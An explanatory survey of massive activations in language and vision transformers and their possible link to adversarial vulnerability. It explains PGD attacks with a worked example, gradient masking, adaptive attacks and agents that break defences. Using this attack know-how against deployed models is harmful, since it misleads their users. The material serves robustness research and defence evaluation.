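# Massive activations in large transformers and their possible link to adversarial vulnerability

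## What must a reader know about transformers and adversarial attacks?

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current language models and many image models. Large transformers have a few massive activations, which are internal values thousands of times larger than those around them. An adversarial attack is a slight, deliberate change to a model's input that causes the model to make a mistake. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) suggested that attacks on image models may work in part by disturbing the massive activations. To judge that idea, a reader needs to know how numbers move through a transformer, how researchers attack models, and how they test defences.

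### One token's path through a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of d numbers, called the token's hidden state. The length d stays the same throughout the network. In DINOv2, a widely used family of image models, d is 384 for the smallest version and 1,536 for the largest. Each of the d positions in the vector is called a feature dimension, and the number at one position for one token is called an activation.

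The hidden state then passes through a stack of blocks, attention blocks and feed-forward blocks in turn. Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, has 64 of them. In the notation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, slightly simplified, each block does this:

h_new = h + F(norm(h))

h is the hidden state entering the block, and F is what the block computes. The block reads a normalised copy of h but adds its output to h itself. The hidden state is therefore a running sum, which is why it is also called the residual stream. A number that an early block adds stays in the sum until a later block adds its negative.

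Normalisation keeps the scale of a block's input steady. Most modern language models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (A learned scale for each dimension usually follows. It can be folded into the next weight matrix, so the formula leaves it out.) Take d = 4. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has length 2 and comes out unchanged. The vector (1000, 1, 1, 1) has a length of almost exactly 1,000 and comes out as roughly (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002). The large entry ends up at a modest 2, and the three ordinary entries shrink five-hundredfold merely because they share a vector with it.

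Vision transformers such as DINOv2 use the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) points out that LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result for a vector whose mean is already zero. One huge entry therefore still shrinks the others, as in the example.

Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalised hidden states by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, which in a language model means itself and the tokens before it. Dividing these dot products by a constant gives the scores. The softmax function turns the scores into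 weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head's output for the token is the weighted average of the value vectors.

Softmax weights always sum to one, so an attention head can't give every token zero weight. If three tokens all score −50, each still gets a third of the weight. Trained heads often put most of their weight on a token that carries little meaning, typically the first in the text. Such a token is called an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) excludes tokens that draw a lot of attention because they matter. It also reports that in Llama and other common language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

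The feed-forward block processes each token separately. In the Llama design, two different matrices each map the normalised vector into a space three or four times wider. The block applies a smooth gating function to one result, multiplies it entry by entry with the other, and uses a third matrix to map the product back to d numbers. The multiplication is relevant to where massive activations originate.

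Transformers can also process tokens that aren't words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into square patches and fed the sequence of patches to an ordinary transformer. This design is now the standard vision transformer. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 patch tokens. The model also adds a class token, which doesn't represent any part of the image, and a classifier reads that token's final hidden state. Patch tokens can all attend to one another, since an image has no "earlier" and "later". The final hidden states of the class token and the patch tokens are the model's features. A small network called a head, which is unrelated to attention heads, turns features into an answer for a task, such as a label for the image or for every pixel.

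### How an attack works

An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to a natural input x but that the model gets wrong. For images, "close" usually means that no colour value differs by more than a cap ε, and the usual cap is ε = 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each may change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. People barely notice the change, if at all.

To find such an input, the attacker runs training backwards. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the loss, a measure of error, goes down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels so that the loss goes up. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular:

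x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attacker moves each pixel by a fixed step α in that direction. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, the projection Π clips it back to that limit. The attacker repeats these steps tens or hundreds of times, often from several random starting points.

Suppose an image has two pixels with values 100 and 45, and a toy classifier answers "cat" whenever the first minus twice the second is above zero. The score is 100 − 90 = 10, so the answer is "cat". The attacker wants the score to fall, which means lowering the first pixel and raising the second. With α = 3 and a cap of 8 levels:

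| Step | Pixels | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 100, 45 | 10 | cat |
| 1 | 97, 48 | 1 | cat |
| 2 | 94, 51 | −8 | not cat |
| 3, before clipping | 91, 54 | −17 | over the limit |
| 3, after clipping | 92, 53 | −14 | not cat |

In this toy example the gradient points the same way everywhere, so a single step of 8 would have worked just as well. That one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method. In a real network the gradient changes as the input changes, so many small steps work better than one big one.

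PGD needs the model's gradients, so the attacker must have white-box access, which means knowing the architecture and the weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. White-box access is a fair assumption for models like DINOv2, whose weights anyone can download.

An attack can also work without labels. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) use PGD to push the features of the altered image away from those of the original. They measure the difference by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Before comparing, they subtract the average features of a set of training images, because some models' features all point in roughly the same direction and would otherwise look alike. They run 50 steps at ε = 8/255. An attack on labels mostly damages the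 task it was built for, whereas one image from this attack can disrupt both classification and segmentation. The experiments in *Robustness Tokens* use a similar attack with 30 steps and the same cap. Both papers also limit the overall distortion to 40 decibels, a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 levels per colour value, so the typical pixel changes by much less than the cap of 8.

The best-tested defence is to put the attack inside the training loop. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, looks for weights θ that solve

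min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which is the worst permitted change δ to the input x with true label y. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed inputs. In practice, PGD searches for δ at every training step, which makes training computationally demanding. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, a network trained this way kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks tried. In the same experiments, a network needed considerably more capacity to resist attack than to classify clean images.

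### How to tell whether a defence works

A defence can look strong without making the model harder to fool if it makes the attacker's gradient useless. This is called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but PGD can't find them.

A model can mask gradients by accident, for example when its output scores are very large, as Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness*. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same positive constant does not change its decisions, since the largest score is still the largest. But the gradient of the usual loss shrinks with the probability that the model assigns to wrong answers. With two classes and a gap of 5 between their scores, that probability is about 0.007. If the scores are multiplied by 100, the gap becomes 500 and the probability becomes e^−500, which the computer rounds to zero. PGD then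 has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in which almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

Other defences break the gradient by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference that were claimed to be secure against white-box attack, and found that seven relied on this effect. Some used operations with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. When an operation had no useful derivative, for instance, they ran it unchanged in the forward pass and replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient in the backward pass. They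 found no sign that adversarial training masks gradients, and their attacks did not invalidate its reported accuracy.

Their paper also lists symptoms that should make a reader suspicious: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or the attack still fails on some images even when ε is large enough to let it replace the whole image.

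Croce and Hein's AutoAttack guards against the more common evaluation mistakes. It is an ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one of them using a loss unaffected by the scale of the model's scores. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masking gradients does not stop it. AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 published models. For all but two, it found lower accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%. It remains the usual benchmark. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a November 2026 paper on reducing the computation needed for adversarial training, selects its models with ten-step PGD and scores them with AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

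Adversarial training still works under this test, but it reduces accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines 186 robust models from a public leaderboard. The best on CIFAR-10 classifies 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, the best reaches 62.12% at half that perturbation. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, the robust ones lose on average 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. This loss is a large part of why a defence that needs little compute and can be added to an existing model would be attractive.

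Still, Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack only as a minimum, since no fixed set of attacks can anticipate every defence. The proper test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence and aims at the defended model as a whole. The contrast is with a weaker procedure that is easy to mistake for it: craft adversarial images on the undefended model, then show them to the defended one. If the defended model gets them right, this may only mean that the images were aimed at something else. (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy call their attacks white-box although the attacker does not know the secret tokens that make up the defence, so by this standard those attacks are not adaptive.)

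Even a sincere adaptive attack can fail to break a weak defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been published with an adaptive evaluation. One defence kept only the k largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, which made the network's output change abruptly with tiny changes to the input and made the gradient useless. The successful attacks were mostly simpler than those in the original papers. Much of the work was in choosing a loss that actually rises as the model gets closer to a mistake. Against defences that try to detect adversarial inputs, it often helped to attack the features by altering the input until its internal representation matched that of a natural image from another class.

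Language-model agents can now do part of this work, which Tramèr and colleagues had concluded nobody could automate. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the paper and code of a defence and asked them for working adversarial examples. In the published version, the best ensemble of agents broke 87% of defences rewritten as teaching exercises and 37% of those in their original research code.

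## What are massive activations, and where do they occur?

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They deliberately kept the definition loose, counting an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median over all tokens and feature dimensions at the same layer. In Llama 2 7B, the largest activation is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. Often fewer than ten activations among tens of millions are massive, yet deleting them can ruin the model's performance.

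### Earlier sightings

Before 2024, several groups came across oversized values while studying something else. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of deleting parts of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT tolerates a good deal of deletion, but BERT-base has two feature dimensions, 308 and 381, whose LayerNorm weights are unusually large in at least half of the layers. Zeroing the LayerNorm weights for these two dimensions, 48 of the model's roughly 110 million weights, raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while doing the same to two random dimensions raised it only to 2.31. Another published copy of BERT-base has its outliers at different positions, so the numbers 308 and 381 have no special meaning.

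The damage also depended on when the dimensions were disabled. On a sentence-similarity task, disabling both after fine-tuning lowered the score by 44.1 points, while disabling them before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.6. So BERT can learn to work without these dimensions, but its performance drops sharply if they are removed once the rest of the network depends on them.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a handful of "rogue dimensions", often only one to three, make almost any two words look alike by cosine similarity in the later layers of models such as GPT-2. In the last layer of the language model XLNet, one dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged about −0.08. The rogue values depended strongly on whether a token was the first in the text or a full stop. Sun and colleagues later pointed out that these values reached about 3,000 in GPT-2.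 Zeroing the rogue dimensions in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the model's predictions. This test can't show whether the model needs them, because every earlier layer could still use them.

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) encountered large values while trying to halve the memory language models need. Their method stores most numbers as 8-bit integers between −127 and 127. The simplest way to convert the numbers is to divide each one by the largest absolute value and multiply by 127. A single outlier can then erase the small values scaled with it. If the largest value is 60, for example, a value of 0.2 becomes 0.42, which rounds to zero.

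Dettmers and colleagues defined an outlier feature as a feature dimension that reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlying values, concentrated in six dimensions. Zeroing the outlier dimensions raised the model's perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens. Dettmers and colleagues solved the memory problem by keeping the outlier dimensions in 16-bit precision.

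### Where the values sit in language models

Sun and colleagues looked at individual activations instead of whole dimensions. For a short sentence, one layer of Llama 2 7B holds about 40,000 activations, and at most four of them are massive. The five largest magnitudes in three models were:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477.3 | 156.9 | 0.2 |
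| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 50.5 | 47.1 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,014.5 | 467.8 | 302.8 | 0.3 |

In Llama 2 13B, the values drop so steeply after the second that the exact threshold hardly matters. In the other two models they decrease more gradually, which is one reason the definition is loose.

Massive activations appear suddenly rather than building up over many layers, so something in one particular layer must produce them. A layer here is an attention block plus the feed-forward block that follows it, so Llama 2 7B has 32 layers. Its massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 and then shrink. In Llama 2 13B, they first appear at layer 4.

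They also keep to a few feature dimensions, whatever the text. In Llama 2 7B these are dimensions 1415 and 2533, and the tokens are the first one in the text and the first full stop or newline. Two dimensions at two tokens make four massive activations. A text with neither a full stop nor a newline has only two. Across the models they examined, Sun and colleagues found three patterns of location:

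- the first token only, as in Llama 2 13B, MPT and GPT-2
- the first token and the first full stop or newline, as in Llama 2 7B
- the first token, various punctuation marks and some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of", as in Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B and Phi-2

Training a model to chat leaves the values and positions of its massive activations largely unchanged. Sun and colleagues inferred that Mixtral 8x7B may have started from Mistral 7B's weights because both models have massive activations in dimension 2070.

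Massive activations are extremely large at very few tokens, unlike outlier features, which are moderately large at many. A massive activation that appears at two tokens in a 4,096-token text is present at about 0.05% of them, far below the 6% that the definition of an outlier feature requires. Sun and colleagues applied that definition and found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of them in a dimension with massive activations.

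### Zeroing and clamping

To test whether the model needs its massive activations, Sun and colleagues changed them only at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They either set the activations to zero or fixed each one at its average value over 100 other texts. They then measured perplexity on three collections of text, including WikiText, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests for which the model had no special training.

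| Model and intervention | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B, zeroed | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B, clamped | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, zeroed | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B, clamped | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Three of the five tests offer two answer choices and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would score about 40% on average. Zeroing four massive activations therefore leaves Llama 2 7B with no measurable ability on these tests. Zeroing four activations of ordinary size did not hurt its performance.

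Clamping the massive activations to their average values did not reduce performance, which suggests that the values don't record anything about the particular text. They also vary little between texts. The largest one in Llama 2 13B, for example, averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of only 14.6. Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as biases, the constant terms that a network adds regardless of its input. However, clamping fixes only the size of the values and leaves them at the same tokens, so the test doesn't show that their location is unimportant.

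### Do all language models depend on them?

Llama 2 turned out to be an extreme case. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on 18 models and found massive activations in all but one, OLMo 2 7B. They also added the special token that normally marks the beginning of a text, which Sun and colleagues had mostly left out. This table gives the perplexity on WikiText for ten of the models:

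| Model | Unchanged | Zeroed | Clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
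| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Clamping the massive activations was harmless in every case, which supports the idea that their values are constants. Zeroing them had effects ranging from catastrophic to unnoticeable, and it barely affected GPT-2, OPT 6.7B and Phi-2. The size of the effect did not consistently follow model size. Within the Gemma 3 family, zeroing raised perplexity from 9.79 to 10.21 in the 1B model, from 6.88 to 172.25 in the 4B model, and hardly at all in the 12B model.

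Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell which models would be harmed by deleting their massive activations. All the catastrophic cases were models with the gated feed-forward block that Llama uses, but Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B also have it and were fine. Damage tended to be worse in models whose values jump early, stay flat and drop at the end, though Gemma 7B was an exception. The presence of a massive activation therefore doesn't show that a model depends on it. This matters for any attack that supposedly works by disturbing these values, because shrinking them is unlikely to do much where deleting them does nothing.

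Some of the rules about location have exceptions too. Gemma 7B and the two Gemma 2 models have massive activations only when the text starts with the beginning-of-text token. In Falcon 7B and two of the Gemma 3 models, massive activations also occur at words that carry a lot of meaning, such as "polished" and "cold". Massive activations are still few, though, and still occur in only a small number of feature dimensions.

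Very large activations can also exceed the range of the number format a model uses. One common 16-bit format can't represent anything above about 65,500, so a larger result becomes infinity, and further calculation with infinity can produce results that aren't numbers. Dettmers and colleagues suspected in 2022 that large values would make 16-bit training unstable in this way. Activations in Gemma 3, Google's 2025 family of open models, exceeded the limit both in ordinary use and during fine-tuning, so Owen and colleagues had to run their Gemma 3 tests in 32-bit precision.

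### Vision transformers

Images have no first word or full stops, so it is not obvious that vision transformers should have massive activations. Sun and colleagues examined three families of vision transformer at the ViT-L size, which has 24 layers and hidden states of length 1,024. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, DINOv2 to produce features that agree across different views of the same unlabelled image, and MAE (masked autoencoder) to fill in missing patches.

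CLIP and DINOv2 have massive activations, fewer than four per image. MAE has none, but its dimension 927 is large at every token, which makes it more like an outlier feature than a massive activation.

As in language models, massive activations in CLIP and DINOv2 occur in fixed feature dimensions and hardly change in size from one image to the next. But they start much later, at layer 13 in CLIP, and occur in patch tokens whose position varies from image to image. In DINOv2 ViT-L they are absent from the last layer's output, so someone who inspected only the final features would miss them.

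Sun and colleagues repeated the intervention on CLIP's two largest activations at layer 13. Zeroing them significantly reduced ImageNet accuracy, while clamping them to their means made a negligible difference. This is the closest precedent for the idea that restoring normal values could protect a model from adversarial attacks, but the experiment used only natural images, so it shows only that clamping has little effect on accuracy when there is no attack.

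The patches that hold the massive activations can also change. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found two or three tokens with massive activations per image in a version of CLIP ViT-L that cuts each image into 256 patches. When they masked the most prominent one so that other tokens could no longer attend to it, another token developed massive activations. Masking that token caused the same change in the next, in a roughly fixed order. An attack that only disabled one such token might therefore achieve little, because another can replace it.

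### High-norm patches and register tokens

Separate research had found the same tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why DINOv2's attention maps, which show where in an image the model attends, contained bright specks in empty background. The specks were patch tokens with an unusually large norm (the length of the whole hidden-state vector). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had one above 150. These high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training.

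A massive activation always gives a vector a large norm, since one entry of 500 makes the norm at least 500. But a vector can also have a large norm without a massive activation. For example, 1,024 entries of 5 each give a norm of 160. Studies that measure norms, as most of those on vision do, can therefore count some tokens that the stricter definition would exclude.

High-norm tokens mostly occur in patches that look like their neighbours, such as a piece of clear sky. Darcet and colleagues tested what these tokens contain by training simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token and 22.8% of the time from a high-norm one. High-norm tokens held more information about the image as a whole. On a set of aircraft photographs, a classifier identified the type of aircraft with 79.1% accuracy from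 a high-norm token and 17.1% from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network discards the local detail of redundant patches and uses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

Their remedy was to train the model with a few spare input tokens, called register tokens, which are learned and represent no part of the image. One register was enough to make the high-norm patches disappear, though they used four in most experiments. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%. A method for finding objects without labels, which depends on clean patch features, improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset.

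In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, however, Sun and colleagues found that the massive activations had moved to the third of the four registers, with none left in the patch tokens. They replaced the features of all four registers, at every layer, with averages over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0%, and in the three smaller models it changed by at most 0.2 points. Accuracy should have dropped if the registers were storing information about each image, so Sun and colleagues see the registers as another constant bias.

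Both findings can be true, because a classifier can read information from a token even if the network itself never uses it. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeats many of Darcet's experiments and offers some support for this reading. In its tests, giving a classifier the registers in addition to the usual features brought no real improvement. For ImageNet classification, at least, the constant part seems to be what the network needs.

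The model does need these large values somewhere. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart of CLIP, to fewer than ten neurons in its feed-forward blocks. Silencing these neurons lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. When the researchers instead redirected the neurons' output to an extra, untrained token, accuracy stayed at 71.3% and the high-norm patches disappeared.

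### Which image models have them?

Pulfer and colleagues base their hypothesis about adversarial attacks partly on model size, so it matters which sizes have massive activations. The pattern is fairly clear in DINOv2. Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in ViT-L and larger models, Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in ViT-S, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in ViT-S or ViT-B.

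Baxevanakis and colleagues saw strong specks in ViT-L's attention maps but no matching high norms in its final features. This fits the observation that the model's massive activations disappear before the final output.

Other families don't follow the same rule. The next table includes results from tests for high-norm tokens and from Sun and colleagues' stricter test. The MAE entries come from the stricter test. DeiT-III was trained on labelled images, and DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2.

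| Family | Below ViT-L | ViT-L and above |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | absent in ViT-S and ViT-B | present |
| OpenCLIP | present in ViT-B | present |
| DeiT-III | present in ViT-S, ViT-M and ViT-B | present |
| MAE | absent in ViT-B | absent in ViT-L |
| DINO | absent | no such model tested |

OpenCLIP's base model has higher norms than its much larger ViT-H. Model size matters within DINOv2, but across families the training method matters at least as much. Comparing small and large DINOv2 models can't isolate the effect of massive activations, because the models also differ in depth, width and general ability. Small OpenCLIP or DeiT-III models, which have high-norm tokens despite their size, would be a useful check.

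Models that combine vision with language are just as varied. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of them, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each consists of a language model that receives image tokens from a separate vision network. All the underlying language models have massive activations on text, but only ten of the 25 combined models form them on image tokens, in 1.7% to 100% of images depending on the model. The largest value reached at least 5,278 times the median in each of those ten models, and at most 877 times the median in the other fifteen.

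The result depends on using the original definition. A popular alternative compares an activation with the other entries of the same token instead of with the whole layer, and under that definition 23 of the 25 models seem to have massive activations in every image. In most models, it flags more than 80% of image tokens, while the original definition flags at most 1%. Some 2026 work on robustness uses the term even more broadly, so different papers can report results about quite different sets of activations.

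Ngnawé and colleagues also found that massive activations are much less stable on image tokens than on text. Ordinary image corruptions often create them or move them to another token, and a deliberate change of one level in 255 per colour value can create or remove them in nine of the ten models. The model's answer usually stays the same.

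## How does a trained network produce them?

Massive activations come from the weights of one or two early feed-forward blocks. These weights barely respond to most tokens, but when a token's hidden state points in one particular direction, they add values in the hundreds or thousands to it. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun and colleagues worked out the steps for the Llama and Qwen families of language models. (Mingjie Sun led the separate team that named massive activations in 2024.)

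### Rise, plateau and fall

Every block adds its output to the running sum, so researchers can examine each block's contribution separately. Shangwen Sun and colleagues did this and found that massive activations enter the sum in one or two early blocks, which they call step-up blocks. Near the end of the network, step-down blocks remove them by adding values of about the same size and the opposite sign.

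| Model | Blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Odd-numbered blocks are attention and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward, so block 4 is the feed-forward half of layer 2. All the step-up blocks in the table are feed-forward, but some of the step-down blocks are attention.

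The middle blocks don't have to maintain the massive activations. They add to the same feature dimensions, but their contributions are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

If the running sum carries the values, they should get lost in a network without one. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested this and found that without residual connections, large values still appear in early layers but mostly fail to reach later ones. The paper also found an exception to the sudden jump in ResNet-18, an older kind of image network, where the values grow a little with each layer.

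Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, reached a similar explanation by approximating each layer with a linear map. The direction that the map stretches most predicts the sudden jump in a token's norm. They attribute the drop at the end to negative eigenvalues. A map with a negative eigenvalue reverses the direction of some vectors, as a step-down block must do to cancel a large value.

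### A block that squares its input

To see why a feed-forward block can produce such large numbers, write x for a token's normalised hidden state. The Llama feed-forward block computes

F(x) = D · ( SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux )

The matrices G and U each map x into a wider space, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and D maps the product back to d numbers. Each entry of the wider vector is called a neuron. The smooth gating function SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^−t) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. For example, SiLU(10) is 9.9995 and SiLU(−10) is about −0.0005.

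Let g_i and u_i be the rows of G and U that belong to neuron i. In Llama 2 7B, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that SiLU hardly changes its input for tokens with massive activations, so they replaced SiLU(t) with t. The output in feature dimension k is then

F(x)_k ≈ Σ_i D_ki (g_i · x)(u_i · x) = xᵀ A_k x, with A_k = Σ_i D_ki g_i u_iᵀ

This is a quadratic form, so doubling x would quadruple the output. Only the symmetric part of the matrix matters, because xᵀAx and xᵀAᵀx are the same number. So A_k can be replaced with S_k = (A_k + A_kᵀ)/2. A symmetric matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors of length one, s_1 to s_d, each with an eigenvalue λ_j, and the quadratic form splits into

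xᵀ S_k x = Σ_j λ_j (s_j · x)²

For most feature dimensions, none of the eigenvalues stands out. For the dimensions that have massive activations, one eigenvalue λ is far larger than the rest, and the sum reduces to a single term:

F(x)_k ≈ λ (s · x)²

RMSNorm fixes the length of x at √d, and s has length one. Their dot product is therefore √d · cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Squaring it gives

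F(x)_k ≈ λ · d · cos² θ

Llama 2 7B has d = 4,096. With an illustrative eigenvalue of λ = 0.6, the output depends on the cosine as follows:

| cos θ | Output in dimension k |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 1,990 |
| 0.3 | about 220 |
| 0.05 | about 6 |
| 0.016, typical of a random direction | about 0.6 |

The last row follows because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The average of cos² θ over random directions is 1/d, which makes the average output equal to λ. A token that points almost exactly along s thus gets an output more than 3,000 times larger than the average for a token pointing in a random direction, although normalisation has given both vectors the same length.

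The formula explains most of what researchers had observed. Massive activations appear in only a few feature dimensions because only a few of the matrices S_k have such a dominant eigenvalue. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the unusually large matrices belong to dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062, the same dimensions that have massive activations. The activations occur at few tokens because few tokens point along s.

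They also rise together, because the affected dimensions share nearly the same s. If one dimension has an eigenvalue of 0.6 and another has 0.3, the second receives half as much as the first at every token. A square can't be negative, so a dimension with a negative λ always gets a negative massive activation, like the largest one in Llama 2 13B.

The weights may explain why the direction is shared. In the step-up block, D has abnormally large entries for certain neurons, and for those neurons g_i and u_i are nearly parallel. If both point along s, with g_i = a·s and u_i = b·s, the neuron contributes D_ki · a · b · (s · x)² to dimension k. The same neuron can contribute to several dimensions, with a different weight D_ki for each, but every contribution is proportional to (s · x)².

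The gated design helps a network produce massive activations efficiently, but it isn't necessary. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different feed-forward blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with the gated block and 3,369 with an older ungated block that uses GELU, a smooth threshold function. It was only 688 with a single linear layer instead, and 637 with attention blocks only. In those last two models, the values had to build up over several layers.

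### How the first token comes to point the right way

A large eigenvalue has no effect until some token points along s. Attention can easily turn the first token of a text in that direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always one, whatever its query and key are. The attention block therefore only multiplies the token's normalised hidden state by a matrix that is the same for every text. Training can shape this matrix so that it turns almost any first token towards s.

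Any other token gets a mixture of value vectors that depends on the text before it, which makes a reliable turn much harder. (A text that repeats a single word is an odd case, since an average of identical vectors is still the same vector.)

Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested how much the identity of the first token matters by putting every token in the vocabulary in first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there, and in all seven models tested the share was above 98%. The same tokens rarely developed them in later positions. Most of the tokens that didn't develop them in first position were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose vectors had probably received few updates and were still close to their random starting values.

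Full stops and newlines develop massive activations in much the same way as the first token. Their vectors line up with the learned scale in RMSNorm, so they are unusually large after normalisation. This leads several heads in the early attention blocks to put most of a full stop's attention on the full stop itself, whatever came before. The full stop is then nearly as isolated as a first token, and the same kind of fixed matrix can turn its vector towards s.

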